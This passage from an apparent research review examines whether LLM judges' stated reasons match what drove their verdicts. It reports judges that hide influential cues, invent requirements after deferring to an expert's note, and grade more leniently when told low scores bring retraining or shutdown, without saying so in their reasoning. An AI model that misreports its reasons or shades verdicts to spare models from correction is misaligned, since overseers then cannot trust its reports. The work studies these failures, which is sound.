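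If that is right, people who check facts should benefit more from evidence than from argument. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports this with ten experiments on a task very close to grading, in which raters decided whether sentences written by a model were true. The researchers varied whether raters saw an AI assistant's search results, selected excerpts, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing verdicts and confidence scores led raters to over-rely on the assistant, while showing only search results and excerpts did not. A combined system that used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating otherwise also worked best when people saw only the evidence.

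Over-reliance also causes problems when the same people supply the labels used to validate a judge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks, some with a model's suggested labels. The suggestions made the annotators more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against the influenced labels, its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 on some categories.

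The same effect would bias the correction that combines human and model verdicts. In the earlier example, where people passed 49% of the labelled answers, the corrected estimate was 51%. If seeing the judge's verdicts had moved people's pass rate a third of the way towards the judge's 58%, they would have passed 52% and the corrected estimate would have been 54%. Raters should therefore label the validation answers before they see the judge's verdicts or reasons.

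### Finding faults and checking the reasons

A judge's reasons can save a reader much of the search for a fault if they say where it is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they invented some bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of people and models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and invented fewer. Models have improved greatly since then, but a person may still be useful for catching invented bugs after a model has written its critique.

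Other tests found many wrong reasons. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had models mark faulty passages in texts and explain each mark, then checked 216 of the results by hand. About half of the marks and half of the reasons were correct. The models often noticed a real problem but named the wrong kind, such as calling a contradiction incoherent. A writer could still use such a mark to find the passage, but the reason might lead to the wrong fix.

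In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), experts checked 1,756 model-written explanations of software bugs and their repairs, and found 69.3% of the explanations incorrect. Even with the developer's own repair, the bug report and the failing tests, they needed three minutes per explanation. Two experts checked each one, which took 178 hours in total.

This makes it hard to get both scalability and explainability from model judges. At $25 an hour, three minutes of checking costs $1.25, about 300 times the 0.4 cents it costs to write a short rationale. Even without checking, a person who reads a 150-word rationale in 40 seconds would need about 11,000 hours to read a million of them, which would cost $280,000, compared with $20,000 for the judge. Nearly all rationales in any large evaluation therefore go unread, and they can help readers only if someone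 selects the right ones, such as those for contested or uncertain verdicts.

### Summarizing a judge's policy

A single description of how the judge decides can spare readers from going through thousands of separate rationales. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for judges that classify text as harmful or harmless. Its first method, CLoVE, explains single verdicts.

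1. A separate language model lists concepts that would support each possible verdict.
2. LIME, a standard tool for estimating how much each input word influences a model's output, picks out the words that mattered most.
3. Another language model discards every concept that these words don't support.

One judge wrongly classified a cooking question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. CLoVE's explanation was "harmful because cutting off heads, distressing imagery, despite culinary context, genuine inquiry". A developer could then add an exception for cooking to the judge's criteria.

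The second method, GloVE, condenses many such explanations into a short list of rules. It groups similar concepts and proposes a common label for each group. It then checks which concepts the label covers, using a program that estimates whether one statement implies another, merges those concepts, and repeats the process. Each rule has the form "harmful if one concept is present, despite others".

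Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of texts on which GloVE's rules and the judge give the same verdict. For IBM's Granite Guardian, fidelity was 71 to 98% across seven collections of texts, compared with 22 to 71% for GELPE, an older method based on single words. For Meta's Llama Guard, the two methods did about equally well, with 57 to 97% for GloVE and 61 to 99% for GELPE. High fidelity is easy to reach on collections made up almost entirely of harmful requests, since a rule that calls everything harmful would do well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of texts and Llama Guard on 60%.

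Fidelity in this sense means predicting the judge's verdicts, which is weaker than explaining what produced them. When the researchers pasted unrelated text around examples from one collection, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness in the rules, but a developer who relied on the rules to understand the judge would not have learned that irrelevant text could mislead it.

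They also tested whether the rules help people predict a judge. Eighteen people from their own organisation, in two groups, saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and guessed the judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, each made 90 guesses and the difference was about two. No group worked without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped. Here too, readers' approval did not match their measured understanding. The GloVE group rated its rules as more useful (*p* = 0.04), although the researchers report that participants struggled to understand them.

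### Reasons a person can act on

Someone who contests a grade often wants to know what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tests whether explanations provide this information, using denied requests instead of grades. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The explanation from Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, correctly cites the excess assets. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be denied because of the home.

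The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it names, but not the request, could reverse the decision. When several independent rules each require a denial, the explanation must name at least one fact from each rule. In six of the seven rule systems tested, explanations that cited a single correct reason were not recourse-valid in at least 96% of the cases where several reasons applied.

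Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. Every prompt gave the request and the decision, and most also gave the rules. With the standard prompt, which included the rules, the share of recourse-valid explanations for denials with several reasons ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Leading models averaged only 84% when four or more reasons applied. Adding one sentence asking for every rule behind the denial raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%.

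Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not reveal the failures. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC, the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen valid explanation above an invalid one, where 0.5 is guessing. Three model judges reached only 0.56 to 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were true, and they rated 84 to 89% of explanations as good. When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

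Recourse validity is also a lenient measure, because it requires only that some successful change exists. When three of the smaller models had to specify exact changes, 81 to 86% of their explanations proposed something usable, but making those changes reversed the denial in only 17 to 21% of cases. The study also used language models as simulated readers, but it did not test what people would do with the explanations.

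The finding applies most directly to graders with several compulsory criteria. If an essay fails both for missing sources and for exceeding a word limit, a writer who is told only about the sources may fix them and fail again. When the judge adds up points, fixing one fault still raises the score, so an incomplete rationale has some value. A pairwise comparison has no fixed standard to meet, because the verdict also depends on the other answer.

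A bigger difference is that Arunkumar could compute every decision exactly from written rules, which nobody can do for a model judge. Many judges work from only a loose instruction to consider helpfulness and depth. When Gemma-4-31B had to explain denials without seeing the rules, the share of its explanations that were recourse-valid fell from 97% to 58%.

An evaluator can still test a judge's advice by correcting only the fault it named and having the judge grade the answer again. If repeated runs agree, the new verdict shows whether the advice works on that judge. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reason led to the original verdict. If the judge faulted an essay for lacking sources, for example, the grade may rise because adding them made the essay longer, or stay the same because another fault was enough to fail it.

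## Whether judges mention what moved their verdict

In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain what decided a judge's grade, so it is hard to tell whether the rationale left it out. Researchers therefore add a cue to the judge's prompt, which is information that has no bearing on quality, such as a made-up date for each response. If the cue changes the verdict, they know it influenced the judge and can check whether the rationale mentions it.

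### How a cue test works

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested judges on pairs of responses.

1. The researcher takes a question and two responses, and keeps their text and order the same throughout.
2. The researcher labels one response as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. Both dates are invented.
3. The judge picks the better response and gives a reason.
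4. The researcher swaps the labels and asks the judge again.
5. After many pairs, the researcher counts how many verdicts changed and how many rationales mention the labels.

The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels change places. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the labels. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs twice, with these results:

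| Number of pairs | Choice when the first response has the 2025 label | Choice when the second response has it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First | First |
| 2 | Second | Second |
| 4 | First | Second |
| 1 | Second | First |

Five of the ten verdicts changed, so the verdict shift rate is 50%. But the judge chose the first response seven times in one run and four times in the other, a difference of 30 percentage points. Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that changed, but their tables report the difference in how often the judge chose a given response.

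The share of changed verdicts includes accidental changes, because any change in the prompt may reverse the verdict when two responses are almost equally good. Accidental changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in the difference, so it better measures how strongly the label attracts the judge on average. However, it misses the effect of a label that helps some responses and harms others. The difference also sets a minimum for the share of changed verdicts, since a difference of 30 points over 100 pairs requires at least 30 changes. A placebo label, one of the controls in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, can show how many verdicts change when the added text is meaningless.

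The acknowledgment rate also needs care, because Marioriyad and colleagues average over all rationales, including those for pairs whose verdict didn't change. The ten pairs produce 20 rationales. Suppose the judge mentions the date in all ten rationales for the pairs whose verdict changed, and in none of the others. Its acknowledgment rate is only 50%, even though it disclosed the label every time the label mattered. To measure openness directly, they would have to count mentions only among the pairs whose verdict changed.

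### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any rationale, whether they gave a date or the kind of author.

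Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label, which gave the response's date or source, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. They again used 100 pairs from each collection. The table gives their LitBench results for three of the labels. Each shift is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first story, and a mention rate is the share of rationales that refer to the label.

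| Judge | Date: shift | Mentions | Human or machine author: shift | Mentions | Education: shift | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

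All six judges favoured stories labelled "new", "human" and "educated". The most extreme result for dates came from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Swapping the dates reversed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts, but none of its 200 rationales mentioned a date.

On ELI5, two judges mentioned the labels much more often. With date labels, Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales, while Gemma 3 27B shifted by 37 points and mentioned it in 46%. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and Llama 3 70B by 37, but neither mentioned the date. Qwen also mentioned education labels in 76% of its rationales and Gemma in 58%, while no other judge did so in more than 7%. Across all judges and labels, the average mention rate was about 10% on ELI5 and between 1 and 2% on LitBench.

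One possible reason for the gap is that a date can be a sensible basis for judging a factual explanation, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. A date is much harder to defend as a reason for preferring one story to another. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4o never mentioned dates, even on ELI5.

The other labels had smaller effects. Judges tended to favour older authors, and on LitBench they never mentioned age, even though Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 29 points. Gender moved choices by no more than 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no judge mentioned it. Ethnicity also had little effect. On ELI5 the shift was −3 points for Qwen and zero for Gemma, yet Qwen mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma in 25%. A mention therefore doesn't show that a label influenced the verdict, and some of these rationales may have mentioned ethnicity only to dismiss it.

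### What the two rates show together

Qwen mentions the date in 57% of its rationales on ELI5, but this rate doesn't show how often it mentions the date when the date changed its verdict. About 114 of its 200 rationales mention the date and 86 don't. The date changed at least 32 verdicts, which come with 64 rationales. It is possible that all 64 mention the date, or that none do.

A rate of zero is easier to interpret. GPT-4o changed at least 30 ELI5 verdicts and never mentioned the date, so it left the date out every time the date changed its verdict. But with only 30 pairs, the true rate of mention in such cases could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The samples are also too small to establish the weaker preferences. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as written by a language model to those from an unknown source by 4 points. Four changed verdicts would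 all go in the same direction one time in eight by chance.

GPT-4o's results for date labels are identical in the two papers, so the later paper doesn't independently replicate them. Both models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old, dating from the first half of 2024.

The prompt may also have discouraged acknowledgment. On ELI5, Marioriyad and colleagues told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then return its choice followed by a brief explanation. A judge that follows this order writes its explanation too late to affect the choice. The instructions also direct it towards the qualities of the text, so a judge with a sentence or two to write might leave out the label. Asking the judge afterwards whether the dates had affected its choice would show whether it could report their influence. A "yes" would still need checking against the changed verdicts, because models can also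 report influences that had no effect.

### When the judge learns what a low score will do

Labels attached to responses are only one kind of cue. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, added a sentence to the judge's instructions about what would happen to the model it was grading. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from MT-bench and two safety collections, HarmBench and WildGuard. The responses ranged from harmless answers and refusals to openly harmful text. Three judges classified each one as safe or unsafe under four conditions:

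- The instructions mention no consequences.
- Models with consistently low scores will undergo retraining.
- Models with consistently low scores will go out of service permanently.
- Models with consistently high scores will reach millions of users.

There were 18,240 judgments in total. On average, judges became slightly more lenient under all three warnings. The researchers had expected this for the first two, which warned about low scores, but they had expected the promise of wide deployment to make judges stricter. The largest fall in unsafe verdicts on HarmBench came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe without any warning and 23.3% when the instructions mentioned deployment.

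That 9.8-point fall is much larger than average. The main text gives average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency on the two safety collections, but the detailed results in the appendix average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 combinations of judge, warning, collection and type of response, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not move. Greater leniency also corrected some errors. Without a warning, another judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly called 10% of the harmless HarmBench answers unsafe, and this fell to 7.3% with any of the three warnings. The R1-based judge's output also involved some randomness, so part of its change may be due to chance.

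This was the only judge whose chain of thought Gupta and colleagues could read. They searched it for words connected with retraining, withdrawal, deployment, consequences or strategy, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the warnings influenced the judge without appearing in its reasoning.

The search found no matches at all, which is a reason to distrust it. The list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should appear in at least some of the thousands of discussions of harmful requests, even if the judge ignored the warning. A fault in the search, or in how the researchers stored the reasoning, would also produce zero matches. The count is uncertain too, because the appendix lists only 3,460 judgments by this model in the three warning conditions. The results provide some evidence that warnings can change verdicts, but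 much weaker evidence that the reasoning never mentions them. Reading a few hundred of the reasoning chains would help show whether it does.

### Can an incomplete rationale be faithful?

Researchers ran similar tests on ordinary question answering before applying them to judges. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards particular answers and found that the models' chains of thought justified those answers without mentioning the bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer in the prompt and found that models trained to reason at length often followed the hints but rarely mentioned them.

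Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such omissions are not always unfaithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they hold that every explanation leaves something out, so one that omits a hint can still describe other parts of the process accurately. On this view, a test based only on whether the hint is mentioned wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as false.

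Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test with three small models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was a sentence naming the answer a Stanford professor supposedly favoured, a line of metadata, or black squares beside the suggested option. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then tested these apparently unfaithful explanations further.

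One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. Another test trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable explanations contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The results varied considerably between models, and the two tests often disagreed.

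The researchers also generated 128 responses to each question to see whether the hint would eventually appear in the reasoning. If *n* of the responses follow the hint and *c* of those mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

*1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B when *k* was 16. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and taking more samples made little difference with the metadata or the black squares.

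Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the models often detect the hint but leave it out of any one explanation. But if each explanation had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 explanations would contain at least one mention about 90% of the time, and a reader who received only one would still miss the hint in most cases. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't show whether the model's reasoning on an individual question reflects the hint always or only occasionally.

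Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, a way to separate the influence that passes through an intermediate step from the influence that bypasses it. They had each model write one chain of reasoning with the hint and one without, then recombined the chains with the two versions of the question:

*direct effect = P(hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)*

*indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning).*

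*P* is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. The model produces the old reasoning from the question without the hint, and the new reasoning from the question with it. Suppose *P* is 10% with the old reasoning and no hint. If adding only the hint raises *P* to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If only replacing the old reasoning with the new raises *P* to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 percentage points.

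With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the new reasoning didn't mention the professor. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the reasoning, which was more than a justification written afterwards. The researchers also found traces of the hint in the models' internal activations. They saw indirect effects in two larger models too, but with the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

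An indirect effect shows that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not what prompted the reasoning. If the professor's hint leads a model to collect arguments for option B, and those arguments then lead it to choose B, the text did contribute to the answer, but a reader will think the model started from the arguments. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to find mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed. The first two tests led to the same conclusions when repeated on explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

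How the objection applies to a judge depends on when the judge writes its reasons. A judge that reasons before its verdict may pass a label's influence through its reasoning, just as these models did. But Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice first. If the judge followed that order, its rationale could not have influenced the verdict, so replacing it with three dots would have made no difference. The mediation results therefore do not support those rationales, although the general point about brief explanations still applies to them.

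If an explanation can omit a cue and still be faithful, the omission doesn't show that the stated reasons are false. GPT-4o may have responded to the clarity of an answer, with the date deciding between two answers it judged about equally clear. The verdict shifts still stand, because they depend only on the judge's choices. Evaluators also still can't check for this kind of bias by reading rationales, because a rationale that doesn't mention a label is poor evidence that the label had no influence.

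How serious an omission is depends on how much the omitted factor affected the verdict. A short rationale can't avoid leaving out a slight preference for one phrase, but leaving out the label is more serious when swapping it reverses the verdict. In GPT-4's two rationales on Japanese business etiquette, for example, the answers were the same both times, so praise for their content can't explain the reversal.

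### Newer judges and open deference

Some judges do state what influenced them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes judges that openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not acknowledge another bias, which appeared when they learned that an answer was a refined version. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that when recent judges preferred a response with citations, their rationales consistently called it better supported or easier to verify. Judges including GPT-5.5 also sometimes mentioned citations when they declared a tie, so a judge can notice a cue without acting on it. Citations may be easier to acknowledge than an author's age because they sound like a proper reason for a good grade.

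Newer judges don't seem much harder to influence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares judges on twelve tests of bias and subtracts the verdict changes expected by chance. After this correction, GPT-4o changed an average of 8.7 verdicts in 100, and the median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7. The size of the effect depends on the cue. According to studies cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges move towards earlier scores even when told to disregard them, but often ignore a wrong reference answer.

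*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can check an agent's work by running code, querying databases and opening files. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided whether an agent had completed its task, first without a cue and then with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The researchers took the majority verdict of three runs in each condition and compared it with automatic checks of the agent's work. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

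In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the agent with 70% confidence. Readers can see that this verdict is suspect because the rationale mentions both the cue and the evidence against it.

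Brown and colleagues use the term over-trust for cases where the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to match the note. Three language models classified the wrongly reversed verdicts and labeled 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's as over-trust. These percentages don't measure how often the judges mentioned the note, because a judge can defer to a note without mentioning it in its reasons. A note about the verdict itself is also much harder to leave unmentioned than a date beside a story.

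In other reversals, the judge invented a reason. In a text-editing task, the agent had to write three different, non-empty macros, and the judge first scored the work 100% for completeness. When given a note that an expert had found the work unsuccessful, the judge confirmed that the output was correct but speculated about what the reviewer might have disliked. It lowered the score to 88% because two of the macros were not "meaningful", which the task had never required. This speculation appears in the judge's working notes, but its list of checked requirements shows the invented one as an ordinary failure. A reader who sees only that list could not tell that the note had played any part.

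Requiring more detailed reasons did little to stop Sonnet 4.6 from reversing its correct verdicts. A checklist that made it cite evidence for every requirement reduced the share it reversed from 18% to 16%. One sentence telling it not to defer to earlier reviews reduced that share to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts it corrected because of the note from 30% to 12%.

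## Evidence from internal activations and altered inputs

Planting a label tests only that label's influence, and a verdict may depend on something researchers didn't think to plant. They therefore also test rationales in other ways. They cut or change the reasoning to see whether the verdict changes too, try to read the verdict from the model's internal activations before it writes the reasoning, or remove parts of the input to see which ones the verdict depends on.

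| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning | Whether the model needs the text to reach its verdict | Which part of the text mattered, and why |
| Insert different reasoning | Whether text can override the usual verdict | Whether the model's own reasoning produced that verdict |
| Predict the verdict from earlier activations | Whether information about the verdict is already there | Whether the model uses that information |
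| Alter the activations | Whether the change can move the verdict | Whether the model normally decides this way |
| Remove part of the input | Whether the verdict depends on that part | Whether another part carries the same information |

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and used the loss of accuracy as a rough measure of how much the answers depended on the reasoning. By this measure, a model that ignores an inserted mistake and answers correctly is less faithful than one that follows the mistake to a wrong answer. Similarly, a judge that adds up a bill wrongly in its rationale but still gives the right grade is less faithful than one whose mistake leads to a wrong grade.

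*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) repeated such tests on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a social behaviour was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. None of these tasks involved grading.

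For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sport, where 52% changed. They then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. This changed more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms. The models could spot an anachronism without any reasoning, yet they usually followed bad reasoning when given it.

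### Reading the answer before the reasoning

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations, and a probe is a small program that predicts something from them. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Using 500 questions per task, they calculated

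*w = average activation before "yes" answers − average activation before "no" answers.*

They scored another 500 questions by how closely each question's activations pointed in the direction *w*. The table shows how well these scores separated future "yes" answers from "no" answers, measured by AUC (the same measure as Arunkumar's AUROC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | AUC across the five models | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
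|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 |
| Social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 |
| Logic | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 |

The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning helped most on average. The researchers infer that models work out logic answers as they write, but often have an answer to the other tasks before they start.

The paper's result on anachronisms complicates this reading. The probe predicted Qwen 2.5 7B's eventual answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. But the model was right 87% of the time with reasoning and 75% without it, so at least 12% of its answers must have differed between the two conditions. The activations contained enough information to predict the later answer, but the model did not always give that answer when told to reply at once. The prompts also used different worked examples, which may explain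 some of the gap.

### Steering the answer

A probe could also pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. To test whether *w* has any effect, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its response:

*new activation = old activation + α × w.*

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The control was to add equally large changes in random directions at right angles to *w*. Steering along *w* reversed more answers than these random changes did. The share reversed by the random changes levelled off at about half, as one would expect if the model were then guessing.

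The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify the reasoning behind the wrong answers that steering produced. Some responses contained a false premise that supported the wrong answer. In one, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi accepted it after steering and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Other responses stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Some responses had both faults, and this combination became more common as the steering got stronger. Checking whether a rationale supports its verdict would catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, but it would miss the false premise about Messi.

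The steering continued through the tokens of the final answer, so part of its effect may have come from pushing the model straight to "yes" or "no". Such a push would explain the conclusions that didn't follow from the reasoning. The invented premises are better evidence that *w* also affects the reasoning. In one model trained to reason at length, a probe could predict the answer to some extent, but steering rarely changed it. Judges that reason for thousands of tokens may behave more like that model than like the five small ones.

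### Inserting reasons and asking about them

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had one item that the models almost always included. The researchers inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out, for either an absurd reason (Einstein was human, and the writer hates humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). They let the model continue from there, then asked it why the item was missing.

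| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item, absurd reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Explanations that admit the absurd reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Explanations that admit the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the lists, but most explanations gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover more fields. The explanations were much more likely to acknowledge plausible reasons than absurd ones, just as judges were more likely to mention citations than an author's age.

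The low rates for DeepSeek-R1 may understate how often it admits the influence of an inserted reason. Hao and colleagues report asking the question after every response with an inserted reason, including, it seems, the lists that still contained the item and so showed no influence to admit. With the plausible reason, those made up 44% of the lists. If none of them counted as an admission, the model admitted the influence for up to 63% of the lists that omitted the item. The same correction raises its rate for the absurd reason only from 5% to 7%.

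The experiment shows that models follow text in their reasoning even when it is absurd, but it leaves open whether the reasons a judge writes unprompted control its grades to the same degree. The inserted sentence gave an order as well as a reason, and a list of great scientists has no correct answer that might have kept the model from complying. The model gave its explanations after the list, so they correspond to a judge's justification of a grade it has already given.

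### What probes find in judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on 50 open-weight judges, using eight sets of answer pairs with human labels. Cox and colleagues' probes predict the model's own answer, but these predict which answer people preferred, so they test whether a judge's activations contain information missing from its verdict. The table gives accuracy for four of the sets, including LLMBar, which was designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface.

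| Test set | Judge's verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Best probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| MT-bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 62% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |

The 29-point gain on RewardBench 2 is much less impressive than it looks. The probe gets both orders of each pair as input, so the fair comparison is with 68.4%. A program that uses only the lengths of the two answers reaches 96%, so the probe could do very well by learning which length tends to win there.

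The researchers checked for this by removing the influence of length and eight other surface features. On LLMBar, the probe then reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On RewardBench 2, it stayed 8.6 points above the shuffled control. The activations contain some information about quality beyond these features, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

On JudgeBench, the probe gained almost nothing over the averaged verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram connect this with the benchmark's lack of surface cues, since probes help most where length predicts the human label. Another possible reason is that each JudgeBench pair has one verifiably correct answer, which a judge often has to work out, and a probe can't recover an answer the model hasn't computed.

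These judges almost certainly wrote no reasons before their verdicts. The paper doesn't state this directly, but the researchers took each verdict from the probabilities of the verdict tokens after a single pass through the model, so the model had no chance to write a rationale first. The panel even included models trained to reason at length, such as QwQ-32B. An appendix lists about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which sounds like a measure of judges deciding before they reason, but the paper never defines it.

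To find where in the model changes begin to affect the verdict, the researchers also ran each pair in both orders and copied activations from one run into the other, layer by layer. The verdict typically began to change about 58% of the way through the layers, but the researchers could not read it directly from the activations until about 91%. These depths are approximate because they come from ten layers and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. They also describe the computation of a single token, so "early" here refers to the layer, not to whether the judge decides before writing a rationale.

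The result on position bias may be the most useful for explainability. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. This identifies a cause of the verdicts without relying on anything the judge writes, but it requires access to the model's weights, which customers of commercial judges don't have.

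Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to have shown that the information is in the activations and that changing activations can change the verdict. They do not claim to have shown that the judge used the information their probe found.

### A judge that reasons first

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking judges. Each reads a claim with a set of evidence and returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. The judges often chose "supported" or "refuted" for claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second choice.

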